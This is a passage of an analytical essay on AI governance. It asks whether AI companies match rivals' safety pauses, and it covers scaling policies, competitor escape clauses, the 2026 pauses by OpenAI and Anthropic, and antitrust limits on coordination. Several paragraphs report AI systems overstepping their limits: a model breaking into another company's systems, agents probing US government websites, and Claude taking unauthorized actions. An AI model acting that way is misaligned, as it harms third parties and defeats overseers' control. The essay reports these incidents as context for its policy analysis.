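AI also differs from these weapons in ways that mostly make restraint harder. An AI company that pauses may lose revenue, staff and investors to competitors within months, a commercial risk that governments did not face when they gave up nuclear artillery. Two superpowers could settle most nuclear questions between themselves, but AI has more developers, and many of them are private. Sensors can detect a nuclear test from thousands of miles away. Forbidden AI research is harder to detect because, as in biology, the same laboratory can do permitted and forbidden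 work with the same equipment.

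## Company safety policies that depend on competitors

AI companies' published safety policies are a record of how they respond to one another. Since 2023, most leading developers have promised to add specific safeguards once their models reach specific capabilities. Several have also stated what they might do if a competitor is less careful.

### How the policies spread

Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. The policy called for stricter safeguards against misuse and theft at each level of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would pause. Anthropic later explained that one aim was to encourage other companies to introduce similar policies.

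OpenAI (2023) released its first Preparedness Framework on December 18, three months later. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and that same month 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, reports that 11 companies besides Anthropic had published one by early 2026, and that many of them modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

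The order of events and the shared design, in which a dangerous capability triggers a safeguard, suggest copying. So does Anthropic's report that some companies have built filters like its own to block bioweapons requests. But the companies also had reasons in common. The British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and OpenAI presented its framework as a product of its experience in releasing models. After Seoul, a company that published a policy may just have been keeping its promise to governments.

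Laws later gave companies another shared reason to publish frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit new rules in California and the European Union. Anthropic may still have had an indirect influence, since Williams and Freund think the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for those rules. Copying therefore explains the first one or two companies that followed Anthropic better than it explains the rest.

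A promise to pause was also easy to copy, because a company that promised in 2023 to pause at some future level of capability gave up nothing that year. In Clark and Sefton's experiment, people returned cooperation less often when it cost them more, and the same may be true of companies. The spread of these policies is good evidence that rivals will match a promise to pause, but much weaker evidence that they will match an actual pause.

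### The spread of the escape clause

Anthropic was the first company to permit itself to relax safeguards because of a competitor, and others followed. Williams and Freund found a narrow version of this permission in its 2023 policy. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The second version, from October 2024, set a condition that was much easier to meet. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then also press the US government to act.

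Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its own clause that April. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the case in which another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it could adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it

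- judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), shortened the clause to "may adjust our requirements" and kept the same conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism.

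Three companies adopted similar clauses within about six months, which suggests copying. But they could have arrived at the clauses separately, since none wanted to lose customers to a less careful competitor and get no safety benefit in return.

How far the clause lets a company lower its safeguards depends on who else is in the market. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and two companies with OpenAI's clause are both at 8. Neither can cite the other as a reason to lower its safeguards, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. Then a third company releases an equally capable model with safeguards at 3. The first two companies may now drop to just above 3, if they judge that this adds little to the overall risk. The clause doesn't require them to return to 8 if the third company improves.

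How much risk a company adds by dropping its safeguards after a rival does depends on the danger. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one unprotected model, so a second may not make much difference. With loss of control, every poorly guarded system adds a separate chance of disaster. If five companies each release a system with an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 23 percent, even though each company adds no more than 5 percentage points.

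OpenAI has since decided that the whole framework is out of date. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems and its coming model, Astra, approached the framework's highest level of cyber capability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

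### When Anthropic promises to delay

Anthropic's policy changed most in February 2026, when *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, the company will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. But it moved the more demanding standards, such as security against theft by well-resourced states, to a list of recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone.

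Anthropic gave three reasons besides the fear that the least careful developers would set the pace. Tests of dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous, so reaching a threshold did not persuade anybody else to act. Governments had moved slowly. And some safeguards might be impossible for one company to build, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organization RAND had called "currently not possible". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while its competitors pressed ahead.

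Williams and Freund say the change reversed the policy's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. A company that always knew what its competitors were doing might act the same way under either policy, but when it is unsure, the old policy favors caution and the new one favors going ahead.

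The conditions are in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| What Anthropic believes | What it promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has the argument or no longer has a significant lead |
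| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| There is strong evidence that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

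The table leaves out the situation that people who argue for racing usually describe, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic made no promise to delay in that case. One careless competitor cancels the promise in the second row, however careful the others are. If Anthropic has four close competitors, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all four can is 41 percent.

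The evidence also has to be strong, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a row applies. A competitor that wants Anthropic to slow down therefore has to be careful and prove that it is. Anthropic says commitments like these may help avoid an accidental "race to the bottom" if other developers invest in such proof.

If Anthropic partly justifies going ahead when industry-wide risk is high by citing the risk that other companies' systems pose anyway, it must publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. When that reasoning plays a major role, its board and the trust that oversees the company must both approve. These rules allow Anthropic to use the "someone else will build it anyway" argument but require it to put the argument in writing, where others can check it.

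### What changed by July

The table is the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Since version 3.1, in April, the text above the table has also said that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the table does not cover. Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarification. The added sentence does not commit the company to pausing, but it did pause the general release of new advanced models that November (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

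Anthropic also redefined its threshold for counting a model as highly capable. Its models now reach the threshold if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. They also reach it if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI has automated much of the research. If AI tools make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, but other factors keep the overall rate constant, the threshold is not reached.

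*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model did not meet it, though it was uncertain. Anthropic may therefore satisfy the first half of the first row. If so, whether it must delay under that row depends on the second half, how close its competitors are.

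Anthropic will struggle to find clear evidence about its competitors' models. Even people with access to Anthropic's private data have disagreed about Anthropic's own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models the company had in July posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic knows far less about unreleased models at OpenAI or Google DeepMind than METR knew about Anthropic's.

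### What if every developer adopted Appendix A?

Appendix A makes Anthropic a matching rival only if all its close competitors visibly stop. Anthropic would then be in the lead and would have to delay any highly capable model until it could show that the risk was contained. If one competitor stopped and another kept going, Appendix A would not require a delay. Someone who looked only at how Anthropic responded to one company's pause might therefore mistake it for a fixed rival.

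If three developers all follow the same rule and one is six months ahead, the leader must delay, but the other two can continue because they are behind. The delay therefore lasts about six months at most, unless they slow down too. The rule works if that is long enough to make the leader's system safe. Otherwise, the other two catch up, the leader no longer has to delay, and several developers are at the dangerous level instead of one.

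If the three developers are level, the result depends on where they start. If all of them can show that their systems are safe, any developer that stops being able to do so has to delay. If none can, none has to delay, because its rivals haven't shown that their systems are safe either. Both situations can last, as in a trust dilemma. But in the first, a single developer that abandons its safeguards also releases the other two from their promise to delay.

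The third row is the only part of the rule that could move a careless group toward safety. If one developer adopts a better safeguard, the others must make a serious effort to match it, even if it is expensive, provided it would cost them about the same. But one developer has to adopt the safeguard first voluntarily, and the others can proceed before they have matched it. The rule will therefore spread safeguards more easily when they require money than when they require time.

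Universal adoption of such policies would still be better than three developers racing whatever happens, because each would already have promised to respect a verified agreement among all of them. Anthropic itself thinks the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. If an inspector could certify all three at once, none of them would have to go first.

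### Did the revision invite others to weaken theirs?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favorably. They thought it better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to retain a promise it would not honor, and pointed out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold with burdensome consequences. They particularly valued two new requirements, regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a public list of safety goals. They also welcomed the promise to match competitors' better safeguards and encouraged other companies to make similar promises. But they worried that some companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without becoming more open in exchange. They also thought Anthropic had given up the chance to send a credible signal of danger by pausing, which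 might have prompted collective action.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that by endorsing "race logic", Anthropic would leave others less willing to make sacrifices for safety and encourage those who wanted to go ahead regardless. He also thought Anthropic had made its later promises harder to believe. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy bound the company in advance. He also quotes Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who endorsed part of a post defending the change. Bowman wrote that the company had misjudged how favorable conditions for policy and coordination would be by 2026, but that the new commitments still carried some weight.

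It is too early to say whether competitors have weakened their policies because Anthropic did. OpenAI rewrote its policy six months after Anthropic's version 3.0, but gave its own tests and its own security failure as the reasons. The damage to trust is clearer, because a company that reads a rival's promise to pause now knows that the developer best known for making one withdrew it before bearing the full burden of keeping it.

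### The "race to the top"

Amodei (2026) believes that companies copy good practices even when nobody obliges them to, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that many people join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice. When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

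This mechanism doesn't require competitors to care about safety or trust Anthropic, because they have a selfish reason to adopt whatever attracts good staff. But the evidence is thin. Amodei is describing his own company's success, and a competitor that becomes interested in a practice may not have adopted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may name the practice whether or not it mattered to them. Competitors would then overestimate how much it helps with recruiting.

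Amodei concedes that the leading company can do more to raise other companies' safety standards, but also accelerates the field by being ahead. Mowshowitz objects that by racing toward superintelligence in order to lead on safety, Anthropic draws others into both races, and he considers the standard at Anthropic's "top" far too low. He also notes Amodei's admission that the method works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

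They agree that both effects exist but dispute their size. Suppose that copied safeguards cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 percent to 15 percent. If the faster race then raises the remaining risk by half, to 22.5 percent, the world would have been safer without the leader. The two effects cancel out if the increase is a third. Nobody has measured either effect, and doing so would be hard because we can't observe the AI industry without Anthropic.

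### Copying a safeguard but ignoring a pause

Amodei says that competitors respond strongly to Anthropic's good practices. He also says that pausing AI development is infeasible, partly because authoritarian states would build the technology first. Anthropic's policy likewise assumes that less careful developers would go ahead if Anthropic paused. This leaves open why competitors would respond to Anthropic's other practices but not follow it in a pause.

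Adopting a safeguard and pausing change a competitor's incentives in opposite ways. When Anthropic adopts a safeguard that recruits and customers like, a competitor without it looks worse to them, and it can add the safeguard without giving up its place in the race. When Anthropic pauses, its customers need another supplier, so a competitor gains more by continuing. The same company could therefore be a matching rival for safeguards and a replacing rival for pauses. For a similar reason, safeguards can spread more easily than pauses through the process in Granovetter's threshold model, in which each actor joins once enough others have.

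This answer is stronger when the competitor is foreign. An engineer choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI can put pressure on both, but has little influence on a Chinese company that hires from a different pool of people. One could consistently believe that the race to the top works among American companies and that a Chinese developer would ignore a pause by any of them.

But a safeguard can itself require a pause. If a company won't release its model without a safeguard that takes two months to build, a competitor that copies the practice also accepts a two-month delay. Amodei says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. If competitors copy practices that require sacrifices that large, they should sometimes accept a delay as well. If they copy only practices that require little sacrifice, the race to the top is weaker than he suggests.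 He can hold both views only if competitors would copy a modest delay but not a full pause, and he would have to say roughly where between the two they would stop.

The policies themselves also cast doubt on the claim that competitors would ignore a pause. Anthropic has published conditions under which it would delay because its competitors were being careful. Anyone who is sure that no group of competitors would ever do the same must believe that they are all less willing to reciprocate than Anthropic is. More plausibly, several of them would hold back if everyone else did, but each would carry on if only one company stopped.

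## How rival AI companies reacted when one held back

Several AI companies have held back a model or a training run, and their rivals could then do the same, carry on or speed up. These episodes come closer than laboratory games to measuring *q*, the chance that a rival races if one company holds back. But the companies didn't hold back at random, and they usually had a reason that their rivals shared. How much an episode reveals also depends on what the company gave up, whether its rivals could see it, and whether the rivals changed their actions or only their statements.

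### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version. It worried that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It then published larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. This restraint was public, and OpenAI gave up little by it because it had no product to sell. The restraint also applied only to publication, so OpenAI kept developing larger models and announced GPT-3 the following year.

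People who could copy GPT-2 responded differently. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own version but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy that took about $50,000 worth of computing. They justified this partly by saying that their work was not unique, which is the "someone else will build it anyway" argument applied to publishing. Leahy matched OpenAI's restraint, but two people were enough to make a full-sized copy public about ten weeks before OpenAI released the original.

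The company that held back lost much more in the second case. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Google hurried to announce its own chatbot. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous.

Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had rushed ChatGPT out partly because they feared a rival would release a chatbot first. If so, they were responding to a race they imagined rather than filling a gap that Anthropic had left. Anthropic had not announced that it was holding back, so its restraint could not have reassured them.

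Imbrie, Daniels and Toner examined this decision in *Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 Georgetown University study of costly signals in AI. They wrote that a company can make a signal costly in four ways: by making public promises that would be embarrassing to break, or by accepting an upfront cost, a continuing cost, or a cost that it can recover later by behaving well. They thought Anthropic's delay was a real signal, because the company gave up revenue to avoid encouraging a rush. But Anthropic explained the delay only afterward, in the middle of a long document, and hardly anyone noticed. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so she was not judging the two companies from outside.

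Neither case provides much evidence of how rivals respond to a slowdown. In 2019 rivals could see the restraint, but it didn't slow development, and in 2022 they couldn't see the restraint.

### A conditional offer and a petition

In June 2026, Anthropic described itself as something close to a matching rival. In *When AI builds itself*, which discusses the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors, the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and it could verify that they had. It did not promise to go first. It wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it wanted.

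That claim depends on the independence premise, because if the other companies carry on as before, a lone pause changes only who leads. Anthropic expected them to carry on mainly because it is hard to check whether a company has paused. Training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that continued in secret while the others paused could take the lead. This is a good reason to doubt that secret restraint or unverified promises would work, but a weaker reason to think that rivals would ignore a pause they could see.

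No company publicly accepted the offer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, thought a coordinated pause was unlikely with three of the main labs preparing to sell shares to the public.

The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", came out in late July. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted tools for pacing AI development but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause, only the ability to have one later. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition within hours. Endorsing it did not require them to give anything up, and even a rival that wouldn't change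 its behavior in response to others could want a system that slowed everyone.

### OpenAI pauses first

OpenAI was the first to slow down in public. On August 10, Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of the development of Astra, its next major model, because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. The company gave details on August 18, and Constantin (2026) summarized them in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its newest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It had also begun monitoring its riskiest internal work, which added about 20 percent to the computing power that work required. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that the whole field would have to coordinate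 on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime".

This was a better test than GPT-2 or the first Claude, because a leading company had announced that it was slowing its own training. Anthropic did not appear to follow. A few days earlier, it had said that its most capable models would not require a pause as long as it kept to the safeguards in its risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of the companies' usual roles. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg had just published an essay arguing that people worried about AI often overlook its benefits.

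On September 1, Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some of its own work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) explains that, after incidents involving its own models, the company had halted some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened the barriers around its test systems. Judging by its public statements in August, Anthropic had appeared to be carrying on as usual, so it is risky to conclude from other companies' silence that they did nothing. But Anthropic slowed because of its own incidents, so the disclosure is not good evidence that it was responding to OpenAI.

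Pausing was also less of a sacrifice for OpenAI than it might seem. By September 11 it had launched Astra, and demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company short of computing power gives up less by delaying a training run, because it can use the same chips to serve customers. If this influenced OpenAI's decision, its rivals had less reason to see the pause as proof of good intentions.

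### Nine hours in September

On September 12, Amodei (2026) called for the industry to slow down and proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to taking the first step alone, by giving outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. The second step was for companies in democracies to agree on standards and limits on speed, and the third was for governments to coordinate globally. Anthropic did not promise that day to slow down alone.

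Rivals agreed with remarkable speed. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the times:

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei publishes his essay |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, who runs xAI (by then SpaceXAI), writes that "Dario is right" |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman agrees on the need to pace the frontier |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls the direction correct but says the details need work |

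At least in Altman's case, the essay did not change his position. The day before it appeared, Siddiqui reported that Altman had already discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff. Several days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had called "racing forward at all costs" absurd (quoted in Willison, 2026). Altman also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year, in an interview recorded on Friday, before the essay appeared.

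The essay is more likely to have influenced Musk, since he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. But a company that thinks it is behind gains if the leaders slow down, so his support doesn't show that xAI would have held back. David Sacks, a former Trump official, publicly dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, the call for a slowdown was either a bid for rules that would favor them or an election-season stunt.

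Two weeks later OpenAI did stop training its latest models until it was confident of having additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Despite the timing, the pause seems to have been prompted more by OpenAI's own safety problems than by Amodei's essay. OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites, and it had already paused for a similar reason over the summer, before the essay. It also said it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. The essay may still have made the decision easier, because a company has less to fear from investors and staff when its main competitors have all just endorsed slowing down.

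Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators. By the end of November, Amodei wrote, they had begun work.

### Anthropic's delay in November

Anthropic's clearest act of restraint came on November 30, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pre-training its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training. Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to safety, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company would also try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable.

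Anthropic's delay is the best natural experiment in the series, because Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts it with OpenAI's September pause, which did follow a security incident. Rivals could also see the delay, insofar as they believed the announcement. But it is so recent that rivals had only days to respond by early December, and a training schedule takes longer than that to change.

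Later the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested the idea a week earlier, so the idea itself was not a reply to Amodei, though Anthropic's announcement may have affected when OpenAI published the essay. The essay did not commit OpenAI to a new delay.

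By early December, each company's record looked like this:

| Company | What its leaders said | What it is known to have done |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported pacing and shared limits | Paused training in the summer and again in September |
| Anthropic | Called for slowing down | Paused some training environments, admitted outside evaluators, delayed pre-training |
| Google DeepMind | Supported Amodei's direction | No announced delay |
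| xAI | Supported Amodei | No announced delay |
| Meta | Chief scientist signed the petition, chief executive stressed AI's benefits | No announced delay |

All the known delays were at two companies. Estimates of *q* from this table could vary widely, depending on what counts as holding back. Rivals nearly always matched if supportive words count. If only announced delays count, excluding any that a company's own incident could explain, the only possible match is Anthropic's delay in November, two months after OpenAI's September pause. The second count is closer to what the argument for racing is about, but it is probably too strict, because a company can respond to an incident and to its rivals at the same time.

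### Did anyone speed up?

There is no good evidence that any AI company sped up because a rival paused. This is weak evidence against the view that AI companies make up for work a rival holds back. The pauses were short, so rivals had little time to take advantage of them, and a company that did would have had no reason to announce it.

AI companies are speeding up for other reasons, which makes it hard to detect whether they respond when a rival holds back. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at certain well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). METR thought much of the increase came from AI's help with the research. OpenAI had paused twice during that year, but Anthropic would probably have sped up anyway, so comparing its speed before and after the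 pauses could wrongly suggest that it sped up in response. Detecting a response requires comparing a rival's speed with how fast it was already expected to accelerate.

Competition for customers limited how much the companies held back. In early September, Fortune described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers would leave. Axios had listed ways in which both were slowing some of their work in an August article, but wrote that "neither is stopping."

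### Two or three days

How much rivals should respond to a delay depends partly on how much it slows the company down. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay in pre-training would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. He added that the group's model probably underestimated the effect slightly.

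A six-week delay to a training run has little effect because Anthropic's other research continues, and the company can use what it learns in the meantime when the run starts. On this estimate, Anthropic makes up about 95 percent of the lost time.

The group expected more from the waiting period, because it would apply to each new frontier model in turn. Its median estimates were:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
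|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

The first row shows Anthropic's trial if the company continued it throughout the period of rapid progress. The second shows the rule Amodei wants the law to impose on all developers. Lifland says these figures are very uncertain, and they assume that the waiting period applies to every improvement, however small. If only one company waits, another may reach these milestones first, and the world gains less time than the table shows.

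Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. A six-week delay might let a competitor release a better product first, yet hardly affect when anyone builds something dangerous. If so, a rival that cares about customers should find the delay fairly convincing evidence of sincerity, because it is a real commercial sacrifice. It should not convince a rival that cares mainly about who automates AI research first, since an insincere company could easily accept losing two or three days in that race.

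Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, 11 days after they began trading, though other news may have caused the rise. In August, Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, had found it hard to imagine OpenAI's pause not moving its share price strongly if the company had been listed. If investors think a delay makes a company safer, or take it as a sign that its unreleased models are very powerful, then holding back costs less than the companies assume. That would make it easier for a rival to follow, but would also make the delay a weaker signal.

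### Other reasons to slow down together

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the same event alarmed the companies. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin lists that incident first among the causes of the change in mood, followed by evidence that people were trying to use AI to help build biological weapons. Amodei gave the break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The other was that AI had begun to speed up AI research, which was also happening across the industry. If a company learns that its own technology is more dangerous than it thought, it has a reason to slow down regardless of what its rivals do.

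A shared scare explains OpenAI's pauses well, since both followed incidents, but it explains the differences between companies less well. Google, Meta and xAI learned about the same break-in, and Meta had disclosed its own incident, but none of them announced a pause. The scare may have been strongest at companies whose models had misbehaved most seriously or whose staff were already most worried. Fortune reported that some people in the industry saw the summer's pauses as a direct result of the employees' petition. If they are right, the pressure came from inside the companies, and rivals mattered mainly because their employees had also signed.

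Share sales are a less satisfying explanation because they could either encourage caution or discourage it. In June, some observers suspected Anthropic of using a dramatic warning to create excitement before its sale. Martin argued instead that companies about to go public have a strong incentive not to slow down, and he noted that AI stocks fell after the September essay. Anthropic announced its longest delay only after it had raised $81 billion, when the news could no longer reduce the proceeds. That timing fits Martin's view that the coming sale had discouraged restraint, but it also fits several other explanations.

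The prospect of regulation gave all the companies a reason to sound cautious at the same time. Amodei published his September essay 52 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz thought that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. This could explain why the endorsements came almost together, even if no company influenced another. It explains a costly delay less well, especially as President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

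The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which followed that autumn, makes rivals' later actions harder to interpret. According to Amodei, the accord encouraged the whole industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's on outside evaluators. If Google or OpenAI now lets in outside evaluators, it might be copying Anthropic, following the accord, or preparing for a law it expects.

None of these explanations rules out a response to rivals. But pauses became so common in 2026 that some would have followed others by chance. Between July 21 and November 30, about 19 weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model or some training roughly three times, counting a halt to Anthropic's general releases in November. If they had ignored each other and paused at random at that rate, the chance that a given company would pause at least once in any four weeks would still be about 47 percent. So a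 pause within a month of a rival's is very weak evidence that the company was responding to the rival.

### What would isolate a response

More cases alone would not solve this problem quickly, and better records of each case would help more. If a rival's pause raised that 47 percent to 70 percent, a large effect, researchers would need about 35 separate pauses to detect it reliably by the usual statistical standards.

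The most useful evidence would be dated internal plans, because a company decides in advance when a training run will start and how much computing power it will get. Comparing its last plan before a rival's announcement with its next one would show whether it sped up or slowed down, even if it did so quietly. Minutes of the meeting where it changed the plan might show whether anyone mentioned the rival.

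Secret pauses could serve as a comparison group. If Anthropic's rivals slowed down after pauses it announced, but not after pauses it disclosed only later, then seeing the restraint probably made the difference. If they slowed down equally after both, a common cause would be more likely. A company could also choose the date of its announcement at random. For example, if it decided to delay a run for eight weeks, it could draw lots to decide whether to announce the delay in the first week or the fifth. Because the date is random, any difference in rivals' behavior between those weeks should come only from whether they knew about the delay. One company could not do this often enough to learn much, but several could pool their results.

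Outside evaluators with access to several companies are the obvious people to collect such data. METR has already examined Anthropic's internal records and interviewed its staff, and it worked with OpenAI on the July break-in. Evaluators could publish how much each company's plans changed without revealing the plans. They would need the companies' permission, and a company whose plans showed it had taken advantage of a rival's pause would have good reason to refuse.

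### Why the companies can't simply agree

If each company would slow down provided the others did, they could sign a contract to do so, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to delay products or limit output looks much like what the act was written to stop. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

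Good intentions are a weak defense in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional rule that stopped engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The court ruled that they could not justify limiting competition by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

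Courts and officials also have reason to be suspicious of rivals who agree to develop something more slowly. In 1969 the US government sued the largest American carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting it. An agreement between AI labs to slow down could shelter them from competition on safety, or keep out newcomers, while they told the public it was for everyone's protection.

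Antitrust law allows each company to decide independently to slow down, even in response to a rival slowing down. Competitors may also lobby the government together, as the petition's signatories did. It is less clear whether a company can safely announce that it will pause if a particular rival does. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its only competitor to stop competing on price. An open offer to pause for safety has a different purpose, but a cautious lawyer might still advise against making it too specific.

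In 2026, the companies slowed down separately, published separate proposals and asked governments to set common rules. One would expect this from companies that wanted a joint slowdown but feared an antitrust case, but also from companies that wanted to appear willing without being bound. The lack of an agreement is therefore poor evidence that they would all race if the law allowed an agreement.

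There is a fairly easy way to tell the two apart. Companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. A favorable answer would not protect them against private lawsuits, and only Congress could protect them fully. But a company that says it would slow down if its rivals did, and names antitrust law as the obstacle, could submit a specific plan that includes training limits, a start date and an inspector. Its rivals would then have to say whether they would sign.

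## The United States, China and the claim that the other side will race anyway

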